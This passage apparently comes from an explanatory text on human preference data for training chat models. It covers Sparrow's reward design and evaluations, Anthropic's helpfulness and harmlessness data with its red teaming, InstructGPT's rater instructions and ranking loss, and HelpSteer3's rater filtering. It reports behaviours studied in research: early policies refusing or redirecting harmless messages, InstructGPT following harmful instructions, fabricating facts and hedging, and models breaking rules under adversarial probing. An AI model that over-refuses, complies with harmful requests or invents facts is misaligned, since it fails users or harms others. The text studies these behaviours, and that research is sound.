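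This formula adds the two scores. If the average preference score is zero and the penalties are ignored, the warm recommendation from the same example about shares now gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the careful answer gets 0 + 0.95 = 0.95, so their order is reversed. As written, the formula limits the rule term to one point but sets no upper limit on the preference score. Averaging weakens the rule term further. With 20 rules, breaking one of them with certainty lowers the reward by only 0.05. The team's experiment with different rewards shows that the rule term still had an effect in practice, but reranking is the stricter filter.

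The model also needed dialogues to practise on, and it wrote many of these itself, a method known as self-play. In each training episode, the model took an unfinished dialogue, added a user message, a reply from Sparrow or a search query, and received a reward for that line. The longer dialogue could then become the starting point for another episode, so a single question about whales could grow into a conversation of several turns that no person had taken part in. The raters' choices between candidate user lines gave the model a reward for asking good questions.

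Self-play gives the model practice with follow-up questions at little cost. But the same model writes both sides of the conversation, so this training covers only the kinds of user questions the model generates. The reward models must also score dialogues that may be unlike any that raters judged.

### How the finished system performed

The finished Sparrow combined reinforcement learning with reranking over eight samples. To measure how much people liked it, the team had raters choose among responses from Sparrow and two prompted versions of Chinchilla, one with evidence and one without. If all three were equally good, each would be chosen a third of the time. Including both baselines made it less likely that a general preference for quotations would be mistaken for a preference for Sparrow.

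Raters preferred Sparrow's responses more often than the baselines', which shows that the model learned to produce what such raters choose. It is weaker evidence that the responses were better in any other way, because the test used the same kind of judgement as the training data.

In the adversarial test, raters tried to make the model break a particular rule, and they succeeded against Sparrow 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, the original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. The improvement was uneven, and Sparrow did worse on rules that the team had collected less data on.

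The evidence results give more detail about which steps helped. For turns that called for a factual answer, raters judged whether each response with a quotation was both plausible and supported. The table also gives the share of these turns on which the model showed a quotation.

| Model | Samples reranked | Plausible and supported, when it quoted evidence | Quoted evidence when raters wanted it |
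|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla, always searching | None | 61% | 100% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, free to choose | None | 70% | 70% |
| Prompted Chinchilla, free to choose | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| Fine-tuned | None | 57% | 84% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 76% | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 68% | 87% |
| Reinforcement learning (Sparrow) | 8 | 78% | 84% |

Reranking produced most of the improvement, raising the fine-tuned model from 57% to 76%. Adding reinforcement learning brought only two more points, which is well within sampling error for a few hundred responses. Fine-tuning on preferred responses, without reranking, did no better than prompting.

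The 78% covers only the turns on which Sparrow quoted something. Multiplying it by the 84% in the last column suggests that Sparrow gave a plausible answer with good evidence on about 66% of the turns where raters wanted evidence. The same calculation gives about 69% for the fine-tuned model with reranking, so these figures show no sign that reinforcement learning helped. Not every missing quotation was a failure, because raters sometimes decided afterwards that they hadn't needed one.

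Over 631 turns, Sparrow and the raters agreed around 90% of the time on whether a turn needed evidence. The test included 100 conversational questions, such as "How are you?", so that a model that always searched would do badly. In 7% of cases, raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. The causes included raters changing their minds, poor search results, labelling mistakes and medical questions that Sparrow had rightly declined to answer. Glaese and colleagues consider the overall result particularly strong because the only training data for this skill was raters' choices of the best response. It is probably the clearest success of the comparisons, since the model learned when to search without a written rule.

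Raters can prefer a model's answers without finding them better supported, as happened when Sparrow was tested against GopherCite. On single questions, with Sparrow made to search every time, raters preferred its answers 63% of the time (90% confidence interval 56% to 70%). They judged 54% of Sparrow's answers plausible and supported, compared with 59% of GopherCite's, a difference too small to mean much with 121 answers from each model.

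None of these tests measured whether the answers were true. To get a rough estimate, the team collected 200 ordinary conversations, half with Sparrow and half with prompted Chinchilla without search, and some of the researchers checked the factual claims against outside sources. They rated 82% of Sparrow's responses true or mostly true, compared with 63% of Chinchilla's. They rated 63% of Sparrow's responses simply "true", compared with 44% of Chinchilla's. The raters who had held the conversations called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of its conversations, compared with 54% for Chinchilla.

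Sparrow was probably more accurate than the baseline, but the gain can't all be credited to the comparisons. Only Sparrow could use a search engine, which alone might have produced much of the gain. The researchers who scored the answers could presumably tell the systems apart, because only Sparrow quoted sources. They also scored answers to whatever questions raters happened to ask. Glaese and colleagues say that anyone looking for false answers from Sparrow would easily find some.

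The drop in rule-breaking is similarly hard to attribute to the raters' choices alone. Between prompted Chinchilla and the finished Sparrow, the team changed the prompt, fine-tuned the model, added search, trained it on preferences and rules together, and reranked its responses with both kinds of reward model. The drop is evidence for the combined effect of all these changes.

### Rewarding preference alone

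One experiment does separate the choices from the rules. The team trained three models by reinforcement learning, without reranking, and compared each with the fine-tuned model. One received only the preference score, one only the rule score, and one both. (Researchers call this kind of experiment, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, an ablation.)

The model trained on preference alone became more popular with raters but broke the rules more often under adversarial probing. The model trained only on rules broke them less often, but raters liked it less. The model trained on both improved on both measures.

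This result is the most informative one in the Sparrow paper about what the models learned from the comparisons, because the models differ only in their reward, so search, prompts and reranking can't explain the pattern. However, there was only one model for each reward, and some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. Still, the direction fits what Anthropic found in its own data, where helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted.

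One possible reason a reward for being liked would lead to more rule-breaking is that raters who had never done the rule task unknowingly chose rule-breaking responses. For example, a rater who doesn't know about a rule against specific financial advice has no reason to mark down a confident tip about shares. Glaese and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss the rules on which the finished Sparrow still did poorly.

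The Sparrow paper also points to the smaller amount of data on the most distressing rules, and to web pages Sparrow could find to support medical or financial advice, or even stereotypes. A shortage of rule data can't explain what happened to a model that received no rule reward. Search might be part of the explanation, since a quotation can make forbidden advice look well founded to a rater told to look for support.

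Another explanation doesn't require raters to have chosen any rule-breaking responses. Most of the preference data came from ordinary information-seeking dialogues, in which the best response is usually the one that does what the user wants. A model trained on such choices may become more likely to comply with users in general, including users in the adversarial test, who want it to break a rule. To distinguish these explanations, raters who know the rules could check a sample of winning responses. If few of them break a rule, the model must have overgeneralized from reasonable choices.

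The remedy depends on the cause. If raters chose rule-breaking responses unknowingly, teaching them the rules should help. If the model overgeneralised from harmless choices, teaching raters the rules would change few of their choices, and the data would need to include dialogues where the user asks for something the model shouldn't provide. Sparrow's separate rule reward partly covers both cases because it was trained on such dialogues.

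The third model, which was trained on both rewards, improved on both measures. This shows that pleasing raters and following the rules are compatible aims, at least from this starting point. A model can also achieve one without the other, by saying very little to follow nearly every rule or by ignoring the rules to please many raters.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Rules and rater choices both apply to one dialogue at a time. Sparrow's rule against stereotypes forbids saying that women make bad scientists. But if the model rarely mentions women when people ask about notable scientists, no single response breaks the rule. Glaese and colleagues call such patterns distributional harms and tested for them separately.

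Their main test was the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). Each item describes people from different groups and asks a question about them. In an example from *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025), a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the only correct answer is that it's unknown. A second version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes. Without this version, a model that always answered "unknown" would look free of bias.

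On ambiguous questions, accuracy fell from 87% for prompted Chinchilla to 65% after reinforcement learning. The trained model named somebody in about 35% of cases where the correct answer was "I don't know", up from 13%.

The average bias score also rose, from 0.05 to 0.10. It increased in 10 of 11 categories, with larger effects for physical appearance, disability and age. For ambiguous questions, this score is the number of answers that fit a stereotype minus the number that go against it, divided by the number of questions, so zero means that the two kinds of answer are equally common.

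The two results are closely connected, because a model that names somebody more often has more chances to show a bias it already has. Out of 1,000 ambiguous questions, prompted Chinchilla would name somebody in about 130. Its score of 0.05 means that stereotyped answers outnumber the others by 50, so about 90 of the 130 are stereotyped, or 69%. The trained model would name somebody in about 350, with stereotyped answers ahead by 100, which gives 225 out of 350, or 64%. These figures are rough, since the published scores are rounded averages across categories, but they suggest that the trained model was no more inclined towards stereotypes when it did name somebody. Glaese and colleagues likewise attribute much of the increase in the bias score to the model abstaining less.

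In two other tests, Winogender and Winobias, the models had to choose which person a pronoun refers to, with no "I don't know" option. On Winogender, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after training. On the harder part of Winobias, both models were right about 36 percentage points more often when the correct answer fitted a stereotype. So most of this bias was in Chinchilla before it was trained on raters' choices, and there is little evidence that the training strengthened it, other than by making the model answer more often.

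The raters' choices may well have discouraged "I don't know". In a comparison, an admission of ignorance usually appears next to responses that answer the question, and a rater who can't check those answers will often find a plausible one more useful. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) argues more generally that RLHF can treat abstaining as unhelpful. But the BBQ result compares prompted Chinchilla with a model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the comparisons. The test prompt also began with five sample exchanges, which a heavily trained model might simply follow less closely.

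Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce abstention; the effect depends on how the training treats "I don't know". In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a model fine-tuned on examples rather than comparisons scored 97% both on ambiguous BBQ questions and on the versions with enough information to answer.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows this in an experiment where the researchers controlled the penalty for wrong answers exactly. They trained a small model on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. Answering earns more than abstaining on average when the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The model was right about 70% of the time at the start, so answering and abstaining would earn the same on average at a penalty of about 2.3. When trained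 with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. When trained with four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

Raters' choices implicitly determined this reward for Sparrow, and nobody set it directly. The maths experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can turn a modest difference in reward into a large change in behaviour, but less extreme outcomes are possible. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

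Abstaining less isn't always a fault, either. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions and gives both more right and more wrong answers, with about the same net score, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On BBQ's ambiguous questions, however, every extra answer is wrong because abstaining is the only correct response.

### Uneven data and uneven answers

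The team also tested whether Sparrow answered trivia questions equally well when they concerned people of different genders, countries and occupations. On TriviaQA, the largest of three question sets, adding evidence from search results improved accuracy for every group. Across the three sets, adding evidence removed some links between accuracy and group but created others. The search results probably caused these changes, since the team compared the same model with and without evidence.

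Later work has studied how training strengthens biases by varying the data directly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They varied the share of training examples that matched each group in steps of ten percentage points. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data when they answered directly, but close to the proportions in the data when they reasoned first.

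The training method affected the imbalance more than the choice of model or groups did. The imbalance grew most after supervised fine-tuning alone or training that ended with DPO, and least after training that ended with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question. On survey questions that the training data didn't cover, the models still moved towards the majority group, but less strongly.

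These findings don't transfer directly to Sparrow because survey opinions differ from stereotypes about secretaries. They still make it risky to attribute Sparrow's higher bias scores to reinforcement learning, because the earlier step of imitating preferred responses can also amplify an imbalance. Running BBQ on the fine-tuned model and on the three models from the reward experiment would show at which stage the scores rose.

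## Anthropic's assistant and InstructGPT: criteria left open and criteria written down

Sparrow's raters picked the "best" response with little written guidance and applied written rules in a separate task. Two other projects from the spring of 2022 guided raters in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic mostly let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave raters detailed written instructions, including what to do when the criteria conflicted.

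Anthropic's assistant and InstructGPT, like Sparrow, started from Anthropic's three criteria of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In OpenAI's wording, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one doesn't fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. These criteria often conflict. For example, the most helpful response to a request for a convincing phishing email is also the most harmful.

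### Raters who were also the users

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they wanted to test a training method, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. For the helpfulness data, a rater asked the model in a chat window for help with any text-only task. At each turn the model offered two responses, the rater chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Unlike Sparrow's raters, these raters had asked the questions themselves.

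The team expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller, more strictly checked one.

Anthropic's team also chose raters informally. They guessed that people who wrote well and started interesting conversations would also be good judges, so they spot-checked raters' writing but didn't check their choices between responses. Early on, about 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, produced roughly 80% of the data. The team kept the best writers and hired others through the freelancing site Upwork, forming a regular group of about 30. A larger pool worked mainly on harmlessness tasks.

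The team tried having raters review one another's conversations. Raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it was harder to choose between the responses in better conversations. Dismissing people for low agreement would have removed some of the most useful raters.

The criteria were less open than the team's summary suggests. Raters could read a page of expanded instructions, which asked them to check factual claims and never to reward a false one. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. The page calls "$317" a terrible reply, because the model has no way of determining the price. It lists as good a reply that admits this and estimates a few hundred dollars from the distance. The page also says that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

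Raters didn't always follow this advice. They often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected raters to check many facts, and they doubted that human feedback was the best way to train honesty.

Raters compared two responses on a scale that also showed how strongly they preferred one. The instructions told them to pick a button near the middle if the responses were equally good or both had serious problems. The team discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others as wins, regardless of strength. Raters could therefore indirectly keep a pair of bad responses out of the data, which a simple forced choice doesn't allow.

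### Choosing the more harmful response

Harmlessness had its own task and dataset. In this task, called red teaming, raters tried to make the model behave badly, for instance by asking it to help plan a bank robbery or by provoking it into abusive language. At each turn, raters chose the *more* harmful of two responses, and the other response counted as the better one in training.

The team had two reasons for this reversal. Continuing from the worse response let raters lead the model further astray, which exposed more of its weaknesses and suited Anthropic's other research on harmful behaviour. The opposite instruction had also caused mistakes in early trials, because some raters found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response.

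But the reversal left a gap in the data on how to respond well to harmful requests. Suppose a rater asks for help robbing a bank, and the model offers two responses, a flat refusal and a few vague tips. The rater picks the tips, so the next pair of responses continues a conversation in which the assistant is already helping with the robbery. The data correctly ranks the refusal above the tips, but it contains no example of a really good response, such as one that explains why the plan is a bad idea and asks what has driven the user to it.

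Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this a "hostage negotiator". They concluded that their data taught the model what to avoid but not what to do instead, and they advised other developers to have raters choose the better response.

### The size of the dataset

The team collected the comparisons in three stages, using better responses each time.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
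|---|---|---|
| Starting model with 52 billion parameters | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Starting model with reranking, usually over 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

A typical conversation supplied about four comparisons, so the 162,000 comparisons came from roughly 40,000 conversations. During the last stage, some raters could also edit a response, and the team recorded the edited version as better than the original. These pairs make up less than 10% of that stage's data.

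Comparing better responses produced more useful data. The team trained one model on 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage and another, with the same settings, on 44,000 drawn equally from all three stages. Raters clearly preferred the second model.

Choices between better responses were also harder to predict. The team's final preference reward model correctly predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on first-stage data, 70% on second-stage data and 67% on third-stage data. Responses in the later stages were closer in quality, which made them harder for raters and a reward model to rank.

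### How often researchers and raters agreed

Anthropic's researchers checked their agreement with the raters only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons. They made the same choice as the raters about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. This corresponds to a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.26.

Careless rating is only one possible reason. The raters had written the messages and knew what they wanted, whereas the researchers were reading somebody else's conversation. A person who asks how to introduce a new dog to their cat may want reassurance or a list of steps, and a researcher can't always tell which. The sample may also have been unusually difficult, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

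The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the raters' did, even though it was trained only on the raters' choices. This can happen when individual choices are noisy, because a model fitted to many thousands of them averages out some of the slips and personal tastes. Its choices can then match a third party's more closely than any single rater's do.

Researchers still use this dataset, known as HH-RLHF, for example to test statistically whether its raters favoured responses that agreed with them. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) fitted ten language models to the dataset. None reached an AUC of 0.74 at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. When the models also received each response's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, the best reached 0.84.

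None of these four features had much effect alone, but combinations of them did. One possible explanation is how Anthropic collected the data. A refusal usually loses helpfulness comparisons and wins harmlessness comparisons, so its average effect across the dataset could be small. Both kinds of comparison use the same label, "chosen", so a reward model has to infer from the conversation which criterion applied.

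### Helpfulness against harmlessness in the trained models

To measure how far the two goals conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, in mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. For instance, a model trained only on helpfulness data consistently gave higher scores to the responses that raters had marked as more harmful.

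This would be expected if each reward model had learned a simple rule. The response that does what the user asks tends to win in ordinary conversations and lose in red-teaming ones. A reward model trained on both kinds of data has to distinguish the two kinds of request, and larger models did this better. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion.

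The conflict also appeared in early policies, many of which gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than being helpful, because a policy only has to recognise a risky request and decline it, whereas being helpful takes a different skill for every question. Training had therefore pushed harmlessness scores near the top of the range in the data while helpfulness still had room to improve. The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

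In the final models, the conflict was smaller but still present. A policy trained only for helpfulness was far easier to red-team than one trained for both goals, but raters preferred it when they judged helpfulness alone. Bai and colleagues attribute the remaining conflict partly to the missing "hostage negotiator" examples, but they expect some real conflict to persist however developers collect the data.

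The difference between the two policies depended on the questions. In a separate test, professional writers composed exemplary conversations, and raters preferred the replies of the policy trained for both goals to the writers' replies 56% of the time. They preferred the helpfulness-only policy's replies to the writers' 51% of the time, so the order of the two policies was the reverse of that in ordinary conversations. Bai and colleagues attribute the reversal to the writers' prompts, many of which they considered easy and not very realistic.

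Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human choices for helpfulness but replaced human labels for harm with judgements by an AI model that followed written principles. The earlier labels had relied on people's own sense of what was harmful. Raters preferred the resulting assistant to models trained on the earlier human data, and *Constitutional AI* describes it as non-evasive. Since the judge and the guidance changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the written principles alone.

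### InstructGPT's raters and their task

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more closely managed process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI after a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average score of six out of seven for the written replies, but they didn't apply these cut-offs rigidly. They also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

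Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Nearly half were requests to write something, and only about 8% were chat. Because the raters were working on other people's requests, they had to infer what each person wanted. Their instructions were to skip a request if its purpose was very unclear.

For each prompt, raters saw four to nine responses. They first scored each one from one to seven and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses from best to worst, and OpenAI encouraged them to declare ties between responses of similar quality. Like Sparrow's preliminary questions, the yes-or-no questions probably drew raters' attention to faults they might otherwise have missed.

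OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3, its large language model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts, most with replies written by the raters. It then used rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts to train a preference reward model with 6 billion parameters. Finally, it used PPO to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

### From one ranking to 36 pairs

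A ranking of $K$ responses contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, because each of the $K$ responses can be paired with $K-1$ others, and this counts every pair twice. Four responses give six pairs, twice as many as a Sparrow rater's single choice among four, and nine give 36. Across 33,000 prompts, InstructGPT's rankings could have produced anywhere from about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before the team removed ties.

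These pairs contain much less information than the same number of separate comparisons would. A rater who ranks nine responses settles eight comparisons between neighbours, and the other 28 follow from those. If the rater misreads one response and ranks it last instead of first, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem in training. At first they shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate example. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appeared in eight examples, so one pass through the data adjusted the reward model to the same text up to eight times. The reward model overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of the training examples and became worse at predicting new choices.

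The team solved this by training on all the pairs from one prompt together, with the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the pairs from one ranking. Averaging keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The reward model scores each response once, and training uses those scores in every pair to make a single adjustment to the model. This prevents the overfitting. It also takes far less computation, because the model doesn't process a response again for every pair it appears in.

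### Which criterion came first

OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the project, most importantly on what to prioritize. For the training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about".

Suppose a restaurant owner asks for ten glowing reviews to post under false names. One response provides ten convincing reviews, and another declines but offers to draft a message asking real customers for reviews. Under the training instructions, labelers should rank the fake reviews higher because they are what the user wants, but under the evaluation instructions they should usually prefer the second response.

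The published excerpt of the evaluation instructions tells raters to prefer the more truthful and harmless response in most cases. The exception is when the other response is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task isn't in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, raters were to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The instructions are detailed but still end by telling raters to use their best judgement.

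OpenAI put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model to refuse would have meant deciding what it should refuse. Harm depends on how people use a response. Abusive text, for example, is harmful in a customer-service chat but useful to someone building a filter for abuse. The team also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down harmless requests, as Anthropic's early models did.

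InstructGPT behaved as this order of priorities would suggest. In most cases it followed the user's instruction even if doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues consider perhaps its greatest limitation. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. They didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed, so they couldn't measure the effect of the order itself.

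The change probably affected only a small share of the rankings. Few customer requests involved violence, sexual content or harmful advice, and the team found these problems too rarely to detect differences between models. For a request to summarise an article or suggest a story title, the most helpful response is usually harmless as well.

### What the rankings did to InstructGPT

Raters preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples reduced this to 71%. Raters even preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

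These comparisons combine the effects of the written replies and the rankings. The comparison with a model fine-tuned only on the written replies is a better test of the rankings. Raters preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time, so the rankings and reinforcement learning made a large difference.

To see whether the model had learned only its own raters' tastes, the team hired a separate group who had produced no training data. These new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. The team also divided the original raters into five groups and repeatedly trained reward models on four of them. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the groups used for training, and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. So most of what the reward models learned applied to other raters, at least to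 those recruited in the same way.

On tasks where a response should use only information supplied by the user, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but they also call the improvement "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Any gain in truthfulness came even though raters had put helpfulness first throughout the training data. However, invented details also make a summary less helpful.

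InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but the difference disappeared without that request. Of OpenAI's models, the one fine-tuned only on written replies was the least toxic, but raters also liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement in tests for social bias.

OpenAI told raters to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, which may have led InstructGPT to sound unsure even when the answer was clear. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and then listed several factors and possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that raters following the instruction rewarded hedging in general, and that the reward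 model learned to do the same.

### Did written criteria work better?

The published agreement rates are a poor basis for comparing written and open criteria, because the two projects measured agreement between different groups. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. If raters each picked the better response 80% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would match a perfect judge on 80% of comparisons but one another on only 68%. The choice of whom to compare can therefore change the figure by more than the gap between the two projects.

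The closest comparison is with Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, where trained raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. Anthropic's figure is clearly lower. However, a summary can be checked against the original text, while a conversation about a new dog can go well in many ways. Anthropic's raters were also judging replies to their own questions. But Anthropic had already removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences, which should have made agreement easier.

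InstructGPT's own results don't support the idea that screening raters produced its higher agreement. The separate group of raters, who hadn't passed the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, nearly five points more than the screened raters. The margins of error are about 1.5 points or less, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two groups may have judged different sets of responses, and the gap could exist because one set was easier to judge.

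The Sparrow team's experiment is better evidence, because raters judged the same dialogues in both cases and agreed more about specific harm rules than about a general one. That is a good reason to write down what counts as harm. It doesn't settle whether a longer definition of "helpful" would also increase agreement, since helpfulness depends much more than harm does on what a particular user wants.

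It is even harder to say which approach produced the better model. OpenAI began with a larger model, fine-tuned it on replies written by raters and trained it mostly on customers' writing tasks. Anthropic used no such replies and trained on conversations. OpenAI mainly compared its model with GPT-3, while Anthropic mainly compared its model with the one it started from and with professional writers, so the win rates of 85% in one paper and 56% in the other don't show which assistant was better. Both teams reported improved scores on TruthfulQA, but under different conditions.

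A fair test would randomly assign raters to different instructions, show them all the same responses, and then train otherwise identical models on each set of choices. Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how instructions and interfaces affect the data and the resulting model. Written guidance has since become normal in commercial data collection. Lambert writes that buyers and data companies agree on long documents full of special cases and priorities, and he gives InstructGPT's instructions as a popular public example. Outsiders have little chance to compare such documents by their results. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

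## HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena: specialists with reasons and visitors without instructions

HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, two large public sources of more recent comparisons, differ in their guidance even more than InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant did. For HelpSteer3, the chip company NVIDIA pays specialists to compare responses under a long set of rules and write a reason for each choice. Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets anyone put a question to two models and vote for the better response, without telling them what "better" means. Researchers train reward models on comparisons from both.

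### How NVIDIA recruited its raters

NVIDIA released HelpSteer2-Preference, with 9,125 comparisons, in October 2024 and HelpSteer3-Preference, with 40,476, in March 2025. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data. The 2024 set left out code and languages other than English. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that judging such material requires people who know it well, so they set entry requirements for the annotators of each part of the new set.

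| Part | Comparisons | Entry requirement | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | No specialist qualification | Scale AI |
| Science, technology, engineering and maths | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI |
| 13 languages other than English | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated |

HelpSteer3 used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Over half of the raters for general and science questions were in the United States, while the code raters were mostly in the United States, India and Egypt. Sparrow's raters all lived in the United Kingdom.

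The prompts came from real conversations between people and chatbots. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The team removed unsafe prompts beforehand and instructed raters to skip any remaining request for harmful content or for medical, legal or financial advice, even if it was part of a story. HelpSteer3 therefore contains very little evidence about when an assistant should refuse.

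### A graded choice and a written reason

Three to five people judged each pair independently. A rater first scored each response separately for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. The rater then placed the pair on a scale from −3 (the first response was much better) to +3 (the second was much better). The scale has no zero, so raters who saw no difference had to pick a side, and they were instructed to lean towards the shorter response. They could also mark that neither response was valid. Finally, they explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web, but not use AI tools.

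The guidelines ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters were to consider length and complexity only when everything else was equal. They were also to weigh how much an error mattered, not just count errors. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Raters should prefer a response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong over one that gets only the team wrong.

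Some instructions applied only to specialists. Code raters also considered whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style. Language raters penalised responses in the wrong language.

The written reasons give a rough idea of what the raters paid attention to. Wang and colleagues searched them for keywords and found that about half mentioned correctness (62% in the science part), about half mentioned clarity, structure or format, and 31% mentioned length or detail. That last share is higher than one might expect for a tie-breaker, but "detailed" can also mean that a response is complete.

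NVIDIA trained its reward models only on the numerical ratings, not on these reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) shows that using reasons can help a model. In two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, each with about 450 participants, people read written guesses about why they had made a choice and could correct the guesses. Models that used the corrections predicted the same people's later choices more accurately.

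### What the filter removes

To clean the ratings, NVIDIA first dropped any pair for which at least one rater had marked both responses as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three ratings closest to one another. If those three differed by more than two points, it dropped the pair. Otherwise, it averaged them and rounded to a whole number.

Suppose five raters score a pair of responses −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The filter keeps the first three scores, and their average of −1.67 rounds to −2. The released label marks the first response as better, although two of the five raters preferred the second, one of them strongly.

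The rules also ensure that, in every pair used to train a reward model, the three remaining raters preferred the same response. Three ratings within two points of one another can favour different responses only if they are a mixture of −1 and +1. Their average then rounds to zero, and the team didn't train reward models on pairs labelled zero.

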